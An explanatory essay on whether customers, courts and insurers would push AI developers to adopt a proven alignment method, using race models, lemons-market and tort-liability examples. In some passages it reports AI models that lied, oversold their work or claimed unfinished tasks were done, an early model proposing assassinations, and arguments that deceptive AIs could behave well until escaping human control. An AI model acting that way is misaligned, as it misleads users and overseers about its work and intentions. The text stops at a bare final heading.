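# Would customers, courts and insurers make a proven AI alignment method standard?

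## The claim and what it depends on

An AI alignment method is any technique for making an artificial intelligence system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those they rated highly. Such methods are imperfect, and much of the debate about AI risk concerns whether anyone will find a better one. If someone does, would other developers use it?

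A method counts as proven once it works well enough that informed outsiders accept the demonstration. No such method exists as of December 2026. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio complains that people who dismiss the danger cannot offer a way to demonstrably control even current general-purpose systems. Because nobody has seen a proven alignment method spread or fail to spread, all the evidence on whether one would become standard is indirect.

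Some optimists nevertheless expect every serious developer to adopt a proven method, because pressures that already act on ordinary companies would leave them little choice. In its strongest form, the claim is that a business that hands its payroll or software to an AI system wants the system to follow instructions, so it asks suppliers whether they use the method, and a supplier that doesn't loses the sale. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the conventional economic reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*: buyers who know how safe a product is refuse unsafe ones or pay less for them, and a company that releases an unsafe product loses reputation and may face lawsuits or burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should then invest in safety even if it cares only about profit.

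Courts add pressure through liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), expects courts in negligence cases to ask whether a company implemented "well-established alignment techniques and safety practices". Hardly anything is well established yet, so that question puts little pressure on developers. Once a proven method existed, a developer that skipped it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

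Weil considers this inquiry too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip justified driving such a heavy car. Weil expects that courts will likewise not ask whether a company should have built a particular AI system in the first place. But a narrow question about standard techniques is roughly all the optimists need for one proven method to spread.

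An insurer takes on the risk of a loss in exchange for a premium. It then stands to lose money if the developer behaves badly, and it can charge careful developers less or refuse to cover careless ones. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer building and punished reckless building, and they think insurance can do the same for AI. They have a stake in the idea, since Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Trout consults for it.

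### Barnett and Aschenbrenner

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has made the most general version of the argument. He was replying to people who thought the team that built the first human-level AI would decide what such systems value. Barnett doubts that there will be a "first" one in a meaningful sense. He argues that companies usually cater to their customers, that those that don't lose out to those that do, and that laws also constrain them. Market forces and regulation had already shaped commercial products such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and Barnett saw no strong reason for that to change as the products improved. He therefore expected these forces to shape the values of future AIs more than the developers' own values would. He also described developments that could weaken the argument. Training AI has large economies of scale, so a few firms may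 dominate and face little competition. A government might take over development, or developers might become rich enough to have outsized political power.

Barnett's argument assumes that somebody has solved the technical problem, and concerns whose wishes an aligned system would serve. It supports the adoption claim only if we add that customers want systems that serve them and that developers supply such systems by using a proven method. This added step is plausible when the method serves the customer's own purposes, but less obvious when it serves the interests of everybody else.

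Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, based his 2023 argument more on public alarm than on customers' ordinary buying decisions. He thought no one would let a company deploy a system that people widely believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and compared such a release to a drug application with the same risk profile. His model was the covid pandemic, in which society seemed to pay no attention in February 2020 and went into lockdown weeks later. He expected the response to advanced AI to be clumsy but intense, and to involve the press, employees, boards and the national security establishment. The main thing missing for deployment of a very capable system could then be an alignment solution clear enough to produce a consensus that it works, which is close to the definition of a proven method above. He argued that a solution would be enormously valuable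 commercially even if this barrier arose in only half of possible futures.

Despite that prediction, developers have kept deploying models without a proven alignment method. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models which could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier now did most of the programming at the leading AI firms. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that his argument concerned superhuman systems, whose work people can no longer check, and that the great alarm is still to come. But the coding example exposes a gap in his argument, because a model that a developer runs only inside its own laboratories has no customers and needs no release. Neither customer pressure nor a public outcry over a launch would affect it directly.

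### Finding a method and spreading it

People in this debate tend to conflate two claims about markets. The first is that commercial pressure will lead companies to find a way to make advanced AI safe. The second is that it will spread such a method once someone has found it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a method will be found. According to *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, an online summary of his views, he predicts that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aircraft did. In a 2023 exchange that readers discuss under *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, he said that at worst, nobody would work out how to make the systems safe and "we won't deploy them". One reader there replied that the real disagreement was over how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop.

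Barnett has since moved towards LeCun's view. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released models, observed problems and patched them, without anyone discovering a key solution to alignment. They expect this to continue, because AIs will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world.

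If they are right, there may never be a single moment when a proven method arrives. Proof would build up as a track record, and adoption would mean copying a rival's accumulated fixes. This is more comfortable for optimists in one way, because it requires no breakthrough, but it also ties safety to problems people have already seen. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) states the opposing view as its first proposition: "AI safety will not be solved on its own."

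Someone can accept that proposition and still believe the spreading claim. University or government researchers might find the method, and competition might then carry it to every large developer. Or a company might find the method and keep it secret. Aschenbrenner himself asked in a footnote whether alignment techniques would turn into trade secrets if they became a key competitive advantage. The more a method helps its owner sell products, the more reason the owner has to keep it from rivals, and customers, courts and insurers can hardly make a method standard if only one company knows it.

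### Byrnes's objection

The claim depends heavily on the word "serious" in "every serious developer." Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenges this part of the claim in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), a reply to two writers who put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Byrnes grants, for the sake of argument, that alignment has an easy technical solution, but he still considers a catastrophic takeover by out-of-control AI likely because some people won't use it.

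He argues that an AI will permanently escape human control if it is capable enough and pursues some outcome more strongly than it follows orders and norms. He also argues that somebody will build such an AI. Some people will conclude that the best way to make money, win a war or impress investors is to build an AI that pursues that goal as strongly as they do. Others think that catastrophe is impossible, or trust a safeguard that won't work. A growing number may feel that it is unethical to build AIs with no aspirations of their own. A few would build one because they would welcome the replacement of humanity or want to see what happens.

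Commercial and legal pressure could influence some AI developers but not others. It would most easily influence a company seeking profit. It could also influence a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary, because a higher insurance premium or a lost contract costs the same whatever the developer believes. Weil similarly argues that liability can work without agreement about the risks. Someone experimenting out of curiosity would be harder to influence because they have no customers to lose. And if customers came to share the moral objection to subservient AI, some of the pressure would discourage developers from using the method.

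Partial adoption would still reduce the risk, as a calculation with purely illustrative figures shows. If 20 developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. If 19 of them adopt a method that cuts their risk to 0.01%, the total falls to about 1.2%, nearly all of it from the remaining developer. But if that developer's risk was 10% from the start, the total falls only from about 26% to about 10%. Adoption helps least when the developers who refuse the method are also the most dangerous, and Byrnes's list suggests that they often would be.

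How much damage a holdout could do depends on whether everyone else, perhaps with aligned AIs of their own, could stop it. Byrnes likewise says the outcome depends on the balance between offence and defence, on regulation and on many other issues. He allows that reasonable people can disagree, but he does not think a careful person can arrive at an estimate as low as 1%.

### Five conditions

For a proven alignment method to become standard through these pressures, and for that to prevent catastrophe, five things have to be true.

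1. Outsiders can tell that the method works.
2. The pressure to adopt it exceeds the alignment cost, meaning the money, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts by using it.
3. The pressure concerns catastrophic failure and not only everyday faults.
4. The pressure reaches every actor able to cause a catastrophe.
5. The pressure acts in time.

The word "proven" only partly settles whether outsiders can tell that a model is aligned. A buyer needs to know that experts accept the method and that this supplier applied it properly to this model. Checking the second means verifying alignment, which is hard. Askell and colleagues observe that passengers cannot evaluate aviation software either, and that neural networks are notoriously difficult to explain. Developers may misjudge their own systems. Buyers could wait and count failures after release, but that is a poor plan when one failure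 could be irreversible.

The comparison of pressure with cost can be written down. Let $C$ be the alignment cost, $R$ the extra revenue from buyers who prefer an aligned product, $\Delta p$ the amount by which the method lowers the chance of a serious accident, and $D$ what the developer itself would lose in that accident, through damages or otherwise. A developer that cares only about profit adopts the method if

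$$R + \Delta p \cdot D > C.$$

Suppose the method costs \$100 million, brings in \$30 million of extra sales, and lowers the chance of a \$10 billion accident by one percentage point. If the developer would bear the whole loss, the method is worth \$130 million to it, so it adopts. If it would bear only \$2 billion of the loss, the method is worth \$50 million to it and it does not adopt, though society would still gain from adoption. The remaining \$8 billion is an externality, meaning harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Weil notes that these third parties, unlike users, can't respond to harm by taking their business elsewhere.

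The cost, $C$, is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues include testing and research, a slower product (their example is a speed limit on self-driving cars) and possibly losing the chance to be first to market, though they concede that latecomers often do better. A method might also make models more useful, in which case $C$ would be negative and developers would adopt it without outside pressure.

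Pressure on AI developers can be strong without being directed at preventing catastrophe. Customers notice a chatbot that insults them or a coding agent that deletes their files, but not a disposition that would show itself only in a much more powerful system. Aschenbrenner himself drew this distinction, arguing that present methods rely on people spotting bad behaviour, which they can't reliably do in 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to follow. If one proven method fixed both kinds of failure, complaints about everyday faults would be enough to spread it. But if a cheaper technique fixed only the faults that customers see, it could win the market instead.

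Byrnes's objection concerns whether the method would reach every actor, and theft adds to the problem. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends strong security around a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, so that reckless actors cannot steal and deploy unsafe systems. Misuse is another gap, because an AI that faithfully serves a criminal or a dictator is aligned with its user. Bengio warns that even a known way of controlling superhuman AI would not by itself stop people from using it to harm others.

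Pressure that depends on accidents may come too late. Askell and colleagues argue that if progress came in a sudden leap, market forces and liability might do little, because the winner could gain a huge advantage before any market feedback arrived. Regulators can fall behind even when progress is steadier. By the time officials understand a technology and finish the legal process, it may have moved well past the rule (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Amodei also describes political institutions as very slow. Buyers can move faster, because a large customer could require a proven method in its next contract without waiting for anybody to be hurt.

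### Kinds of indirect evidence

Economic models and legal theory can show what a profit-seeking developer would do under stated assumptions, but not whether the assumptions hold. The history of other industries shows how long adoption took in real cases and whether buyers, insurers or governments caused it. Those cases mostly involve devices that are easier to inspect than a neural network.

Surveys record what buyers say they want, and experiments record what they choose, usually with little at stake. What customers did after actual AI failures is better evidence of their priorities. The failures so far are at most near misses, limited harms that show a larger one could have happened, so they are better evidence about everyday faults than about catastrophe. Insurance policies and contracts are useful because companies risk money on the wording, so an insurer that refuses to cover a risk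 reveals something about it that a survey would not. Court cases and bills show which duties developers already have and which ones legislators have only proposed. For armies, hobbyists and criminals, the useful evidence is whether they even have a customer, an insurer or a bank account that a court could reach.

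## Economic models of competing developers

Optimists count on extra sales more than on any other gain that could outweigh the cost of alignment. These sales depend on both what buyers want and what they can recognise.

Suppose a developer earns \$40 billion a year and an alignment method would cost it \$3 billion a year. If 10% of its revenue depends on verified alignment, adopting the method brings in \$4 billion and leaves the developer \$1 billion ahead. But if only a quarter of the buyers behind that 10% can tell an aligned system from one merely marketed as aligned, adoption brings in \$1 billion. The developer then doesn't adopt the method, even though buyers want alignment just as much. It would break even if three quarters of those buyers could tell the difference.

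Even this estimate overstates the developer's gain from the method, because serving extra customers costs money. If the developer keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar after paying for computing, the \$4 billion is worth only \$2.4 billion, and adoption loses money even when every buyer is well informed. Savings from avoided accidents could make up the shortfall. When few buyers are informed, the shortfall is \$2 billion a year. A method that cut the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point would cover that only if the accident would cost the developer itself \$200 billion, far more than most companies could pay in damages.

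### How a rival changes the decision

In the next case, the developer has a rival of the same size. Each company has \$4 billion of sales to customers who can recognise an aligned system and would switch if only the other company offered one. If one company adopts the method, it spends \$3 billion and takes \$4 billion of sales from its rival. The rival can win those sales back by spending \$3 billion itself, so it adopts too. Both companies end up \$3 billion poorer than if neither had adopted, but the method is now standard. This is the simplest form of the mechanism optimists describe, and it doesn't depend on either company's goodwill.

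It stops working if only a quarter of customers can recognise alignment. The first adopter then loses \$2 billion, while its rival loses only \$1 billion by doing nothing.

A race to release first can also stop companies from adopting the method. Suppose the method delays each release, and a company that releases first takes \$4 billion of business from the other. The customers an adopter gains through safety then only replace those it loses by being late, so adopting leaves it \$3 billion worse off whatever its rival does. In this example, an advantage of just over \$1 billion from being first would be enough to make a company decide against adopting.

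Companies may also care about each other's safety, because a disaster at one could bring a crackdown on all of them or harm everybody. The last column of the table shows the case where each developer gains \$2 billion for every company that adopts the method, including itself.

| Who adopts | Customers only | Customers and a race | Customers, a race and a shared interest in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
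| Both developers | −3 | −3 | +1 |
| Only this developer | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Only its rival | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Illustrative yearly gain or loss to one developer, in billions of dollars, compared with neither adopting.*

When the two companies share an interest in safety, both prefer joint adoption to none, but each does better by not adopting, whatever the other does. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem and think responsible AI development could become one. In their view, the usual incentives to be careful appear weaker for AI companies than for companies in other industries. There are externalities, buyers are poorly informed, and when they wrote it was unclear who would be liable if an autonomous system harmed the public. Competition gives each company a further reason to hurry.

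They list five things that make cooperation likelier, four of which correspond to numbers in the last column. The shared gain from cooperating should be large (+1 here), and so should the shared loss when nobody does. A company that adopts alone should not lose much (−1), and one that holds back while its rival adopts should gain little over joint adoption (+2 against +1). The fifth is trust that the other company will cooperate. To make cooperation likelier, they suggest that companies collaborate on research problems they share, open more of their development to oversight, correct harmful misconceptions about AI development and reward adherence to safety standards.

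A binding rule could replace trust, since it would move both companies straight from the bottom row to the top one. Askell and colleagues describe a similar request from Microsoft, which called for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition. Such safeguards might not pay for themselves in the facial recognition market.

All this depends on how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues think an early lead lets a company lock in users and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. But they note that a latecomer can copy the leader's research and wait to see what regulators will demand. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. It also makes the pessimistic assumption that companies want only profit. Askell and colleagues don't find this assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies as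 if they want only profit can help to make them behave that way.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and does not include customers. Each team has a random capability $c$, with every value between 0 and some maximum $\mu$ equally likely. The team then chooses a level of precaution $s$ between 0 and 1. Precaution slows it down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI is safe with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1-s$.

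A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's safe AI no better than a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose there are $n$ teams and none knows anybody's capability, even its own. Cutting precaution by a small amount $\delta$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\delta/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. The same cut costs it $\delta$ of safety in the $1/n$ of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

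$$s=\frac{\mu}{ne},$$

and if that figure is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the level of precaution.

With two teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=1$, each team chooses $s=0.5$, so there is an even chance of disaster. Fear of catastrophe is therefore not enough to make the teams careful, even though they know the risk and a disaster would be as bad for the winner as for everybody else.

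The model gives some reason for hope if a method makes precaution less of a competitive handicap. It measures capability in units of that handicap, so a method that halved the handicap would double $\mu$. In this example, the risk would fall from 50% to zero. The teams would use the method even if no customer asked for it, because they would rather not cause a disaster and could now avoid one without giving up too much of their competitive position.

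*Racing to the precipice* reports, as a surprising result, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. For example, with two teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, there is no risk if neither team knows any capability, because both take full precautions. If each knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts precautions because it has little other hope of winning, and the chance of disaster is about 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows, and the chance rises to about 42%.

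Customers can reward alignment only if developers disclose information about their models. Evidence that a model is safe would help customers, but published scores showing exactly how far ahead a model is could make the race between developers worse. Developers tend to announce both together.

The model has a single prize and no second chance. Askell and colleagues think a race with a definite end is speculative and that companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They cite a 2010 analysis by Breitmoser and colleagues in which such endless races tend to give the leader a monopoly. A leader far in front has less reason to trade safety for speed, so both kinds of race are more dangerous when the competitors are close.

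### Akerlof's lemons

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" showed how a market can shrink or even collapse when buyers can't judge quality. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. People selling used cars know which ones are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on offer. Buyers then offer less and more owners withdraw, until in the extreme case trade stops.

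In an AI version with illustrative prices, an aligned system costs \$80 a month to supply and is worth \$100 to a business, while an unaligned one costs \$30 and is worth \$40. If half the suppliers offer each kind and buyers can't tell them apart, buyers will pay at most \$70. Suppliers of aligned systems lose \$10 on every sale, so they drop the method or leave the market, and the price falls to \$40. Nobody can then buy an aligned system, even though every buyer would have paid \$100 for one they knew was aligned.

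This problem is worse for AI than for used cars. Someone who buys a lemon usually finds out within months, while a customer may use a misaligned system for years without encountering a situation in which it misbehaves. The developer may not know that the system is misaligned either, whereas Akerlof's sellers knew the quality of their cars.

Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee offers little protection against a loss larger than the seller can pay. A brand name works when faults are discovered often enough to damage it. For rare and very large failures, the remaining option is some form of licensing or certification, in which a specialist checks the system and everyone else relies on the result.

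### Tom Davidson and a sceptical reader

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) touches on whether buyers would reward a company for proven alignment. It argues that merging Western companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Hadshar and Davidson wrote that competition can lead developers to cut corners, but also to scrutinise each other's systems and to build safer ones "to the extent that consumers desire this and can tell the difference."

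A reader commenting on *Should there be just one western AGI project* argued for having few projects, comparing each new one to a draw from an urn that holds some misaligned AIs, where a single bad draw could be catastrophic. Tom Davidson replied that a single responsible company might save the rest by finding an alignment solution and sharing it. The reader thought that this, if it happened, would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that companies would give such valuable property to competitors. The reader had also seen no race to the top on safety over the previous year.

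Davidson suggested that a company could profit by proving its AI aligned in a way that its rivals couldn't match. The reader expected only a small effect, like the modest change in buying when products carry labels for good environmental or social conduct. Hardly any customers seemed to mind when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. The reader guessed that fewer than 500 people could check the technical argument, and that perhaps nobody would.

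Davidson thought the comparison with ethical labels failed because an AI that won't betray its user benefits the customer personally, while a supplier's good conduct does not. As for the 500 people, the public often relies on a handful of experts, and here it could defer to a government AI institute or a regulator.

A trusted evaluator is a good answer to the problem of lemons. In the \$40 billion example, it could raise the share of buyers who recognise alignment from a quarter to nearly all, making adoption profitable again. But the evaluator would have to check each model as well as the method. An advantage that rivals can't copy, such as a trade secret, also doesn't make a method standard.

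Davidson and the reader both revised their views in 2025, after several companies had released models that blatantly lied, including OpenAI's o3. The reader and many other customers had switched to these more capable models anyway. The reader now thought it more likely that companies would deploy misaligned AIs and that people would complain but keep using them. The reader expected companies to reduce the lying, at least where it caused noticeable everyday problems, but still saw the episode as small to medium evidence against consumer pressure being effective. Davidson agreed. Other conversations had also made Davidson more worried about races, and Davidson now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

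The reader added that an advanced model might be misaligned and still behave well in ordinary use, as a deceptive model would. Customers would then have no more personal reason to care about alignment than about an ethical label. Davidson conceded that there might be no series of early failures to learn from, but argued that if laboratories had repeatedly caught AIs carrying out well-planned schemes, customers might worry that their own AI would one day steal from them, and pay for one less likely to do so. On that view, demand depends more on published experiments than on customers' own experience, and the companies selling the models are best placed to run those experiments.

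### Methods that pay for themselves

Some methods can become standard without informed buyers. An alignment windfall is an investment that a company expects to help with alignment and also to raise its profits within about a year. The best example is training on human ratings, the method described at the start. Nathan Labenz tested an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, and found it amoral. It once proposed targeted assassinations as a way to slow AI down. OpenAI could hardly have sold that model. Further training on human ratings made it both safer and more valuable, and every large developer now uses some version of the technique.

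Other windfalls are narrower. Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, splits each research task into small steps that people can check. Its customers stake their reputations on the answers, so transparency is part of the product. Tools that show what is happening inside a model can help engineers find bugs as well as deception.

Some safety properties bring no such reward. Training an image classifier to withstand deliberate attacks tends to make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. An AI that avoids acquiring resources and influence may earn less in the short run than one that pursues them. A start-up that plans only a few months ahead will treat these losses as waste. It may also miss large gains that take years of research to find.

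The history of training on human ratings supports the optimists, but only for similar methods. Critics reply that commercial pressure makes systems *appear* to do what users want. A company will pay to prevent an embarrassing launch, but the cheapest way is often to train away the embarrassing behaviour, which may leave faults that customers can't see.

The example of the \$40 billion developer shows how this could block a proven method. Suppose a cheaper technique costs \$0.5 billion and removes only the faults that customers notice. If customers can't tell the difference, it brings in the same \$4 billion of sales and leaves the developer \$3.5 billion after the technique's cost, compared with \$1 billion for the proven method. Customers who want alignment would then pay for the wrong technique. An evaluator could prevent this, but only with tests that the cheaper technique fails.

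Current models give some support to the critics. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. These faults appear mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, where a customer would also find the work hardest to check.

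## Liability theory and harms too large to pay for

Customers who can't tell a good AI system from a bad one can still sue if a system harms them, and so can bystanders. The threat of lawsuits might push a developer to use an alignment method even if customers wouldn't pay extra for it. Most such suits fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as careless driving and medical malpractice.

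Liability turns harm to outsiders into a cost for the company, like wages or electricity. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance per year of doing \$2 billion of damage to outsiders. A developer that must pay for all of it faces an expected loss of \$100 million a year, so it would be willing to spend \$60 million on a fix that removed the danger.

Economists often prefer to tax harmful activities, and Weil used to argue for a carbon tax. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told Daniel Filan that AI needs liability instead. Carbon dioxide is easy to tax because every ton does the same damage, but a flood victim can't trace the loss to one driver. With AI, a victim can often identify the system responsible, while nobody can tell how dangerous a model is from its size. Weil described liability as a "misalignment tax", which he hopes would exceed the cost of alignment.

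### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence case, a victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of an accident, $P$, multiplied by the loss, $L$. Omitting the precaution is negligent if

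$$B < PL.$$

When a precaution only makes an accident less likely, $P$ should be the reduction in the accident's probability. In the example above, $PL$ is \$100 million, so a developer that skipped the \$60 million fix would be negligent. If the fix cost \$150 million, the developer could skip it and would owe the victims nothing.

Under strict liability, a victim has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm, not that the defendant was careless. Courts apply this rule to activities that stay unusually dangerous even when people are careful, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The developer would still buy the \$60 million fix. It would still reject the \$150 million one, because paying damages is cheaper, but it would now have to compensate the victims of an accident it had chosen not to prevent.

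So if courts are well informed, negligence and strict liability lead to the same choice about any precaution that a court can examine. They differ on decisions that courts seldom examine, such as whether the trip in Weil's SUV example was worth the risk. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that strict liability makes people weigh these decisions too. For an AI developer, they include how powerful a system to build and whether to wait six months for better safety tools. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for new precautions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, counts this as a major advantage over negligence.

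In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates negligence. A court can find that releasing a system at all was careless, just as judges have said that a drug company must not sell a medicine too harmful for anyone to take. A developer that released a dangerous model and then told the jury that nobody could have made it safer would invite punitive damages, an award above the victim's loss. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried to defend itself by calling its model's behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all say they took reasonable precautions.

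He also worries that strict liability would discourage useful products. A model that teaches programming well will teach a few people who later use the skill to steal, and a strict rule with no exceptions would make its developer pay for what they steal. Weil answers that governments can subsidise any benefits AI brings to outsiders without also letting developers impose risks for free. According to The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms*, broader liability would make it substantially more expensive to compensate injuries through insurance. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use different rules for different kinds of AI harm.

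This dispute matters more for finding an alignment method than for getting companies to adopt one, because even under a negligence rule, courts could hold a company liable for ignoring a proven method.

### How a proven method becomes reasonable care

If an alignment method were proven, a victim could name it as a step that would have made the AI system safe, which victims can't do now. An expert witness could tell the jury what the method costs and how much it reduces the risk, the quantities in Hand's formula, and that competitors use it. Weil gave Filan the hypothetical example of a standard precaution that Anthropic and Google DeepMind take and Meta doesn't.

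Courts could require the method before most of the industry had adopted it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, writing of some precautions that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." An AI company therefore could not safely rely on the defense that its rivals had not adopted the method either.

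A victim would have a stronger case if the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that writes technical standards, recommended the method, because ignoring it would then be evidence of negligence. If a regulation required the method, a violation could establish negligence automatically. The method would also help victims in product liability cases. Product liability is called strict, but a claim about a product's design often depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. A version of the same model trained with the proven method would be an obvious candidate for that alternative.

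Ramakrishnan suggests that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer could tell executives that following best practice may save the firm from ruin if something goes wrong. Under strict liability, a careful firm pays the same compensation after an accident as a careless one, so the lawyer could not make that argument. Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures could impose extra penalties on a developer that caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable rival used, and could make its directors personally liable. Each company that adopted a method would then increase the legal risk for those that refused to adopt it.

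Victims would still have trouble proving that the developer had omitted the method or applied it badly, and that proper use would have prevented this particular harm. Many of the experts who could explain this to a jury used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury should be free to infer negligence from the behaviour alone. This would help victims, but a developer that had used the method properly might then lose in court too, so adopting the method would be less reliable protection against liability.

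### The judgment-proof problem

All of this depends on the developer being able to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that can't. A company cannot lose more than it owns. If it has assets $A$, a disaster with probability $p$ and a loss $L$ larger than $A$ has an expected cost of $pL$ to society but only $pA$ to the company.

Suppose a developer is worth \$100 billion and its system has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a \$10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is \$10 billion a year. If a proven method would remove the risk for \$3 billion a year, society would gain \$7 billion a year from its use. But the developer can't lose more than its assets, so its expected loss is at most \$100 million a year, and it rejects the method. It would need assets of \$3 trillion before the threat of damages justified the expense.

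The threat of liability should affect the few technology companies worth trillions of dollars more than it affects a start-up. But a high market value doesn't mean a company has the money to compensate victims, and that value could collapse on the day of the catastrophe.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that the covid pandemic cost the United States \$16 trillion and that Hurricane Katrina caused \$125 billion in damage. Even damage on Katrina's scale would bankrupt the developer in the example. Weil observes in *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, that once damages exceed what a company and its insurers can pay, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

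A negligence rule can help a little here. Under strict liability, a precaution saves a company only the damages it prevents. Under negligence, a precaution that satisfies the court also frees the company from paying for accidents that still happen. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has \$5 billion in assets, a 2% chance of causing \$200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety regimes.

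| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected total cost to society | Expected cost to developer under strict liability | Expected cost to developer if courts require the advanced regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

*Ramakrishnan's illustrative prices and risks, with the expected costs that follow from them. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column assumes a negligence rule.*

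The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Negligence would move the developer up to the advanced regime if courts treated that as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would also give it a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but the numbers don't support this, because that regime costs \$200 million and a developer that takes no precautions expects to lose only \$100 million. Even if courts demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer would do better by ignoring them. Negligence fails in the \$10 trillion example for the same reason.

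Economists also disagree about whether negligence or strict liability is better when a defendant can't pay. Shavell's analysis favours negligence, but it concerns care that takes effort rather than money. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002), Richard MacMinn found that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. An alignment method would mostly cost money.

The prospect of bankruptcy may even make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the trial. Its best hope may be to gamble on a new, riskier system that could earn enough to cover the judgment. If that system causes a second disaster, the company loses little, because it was about to lose almost everything anyway.

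Some catastrophes would make lawsuits impossible, by destroying the courts or killing everyone. The risk of dying gives a company's executives some reason for caution whatever the law is, but their own stake is tiny compared with everyone else's. Weil asked Filan to consider a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making \$100 billion. Weil considers this a bad bet for the world but a good one for the company.

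Friedman would make rival developers pay whatever the responsible company can't, with riskier companies paying more. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others and share alignment tools with them, which might stop a company from keeping a proven method secret. But if the industry consisted of five companies worth \$100 billion each, it could pay at most \$500 billion for a \$10 trillion catastrophe. If one company had a 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe each year, the expected cost to the whole industry would be \$500 million a year, still far less than the method's \$3 billion cost.

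### Weil's proposal

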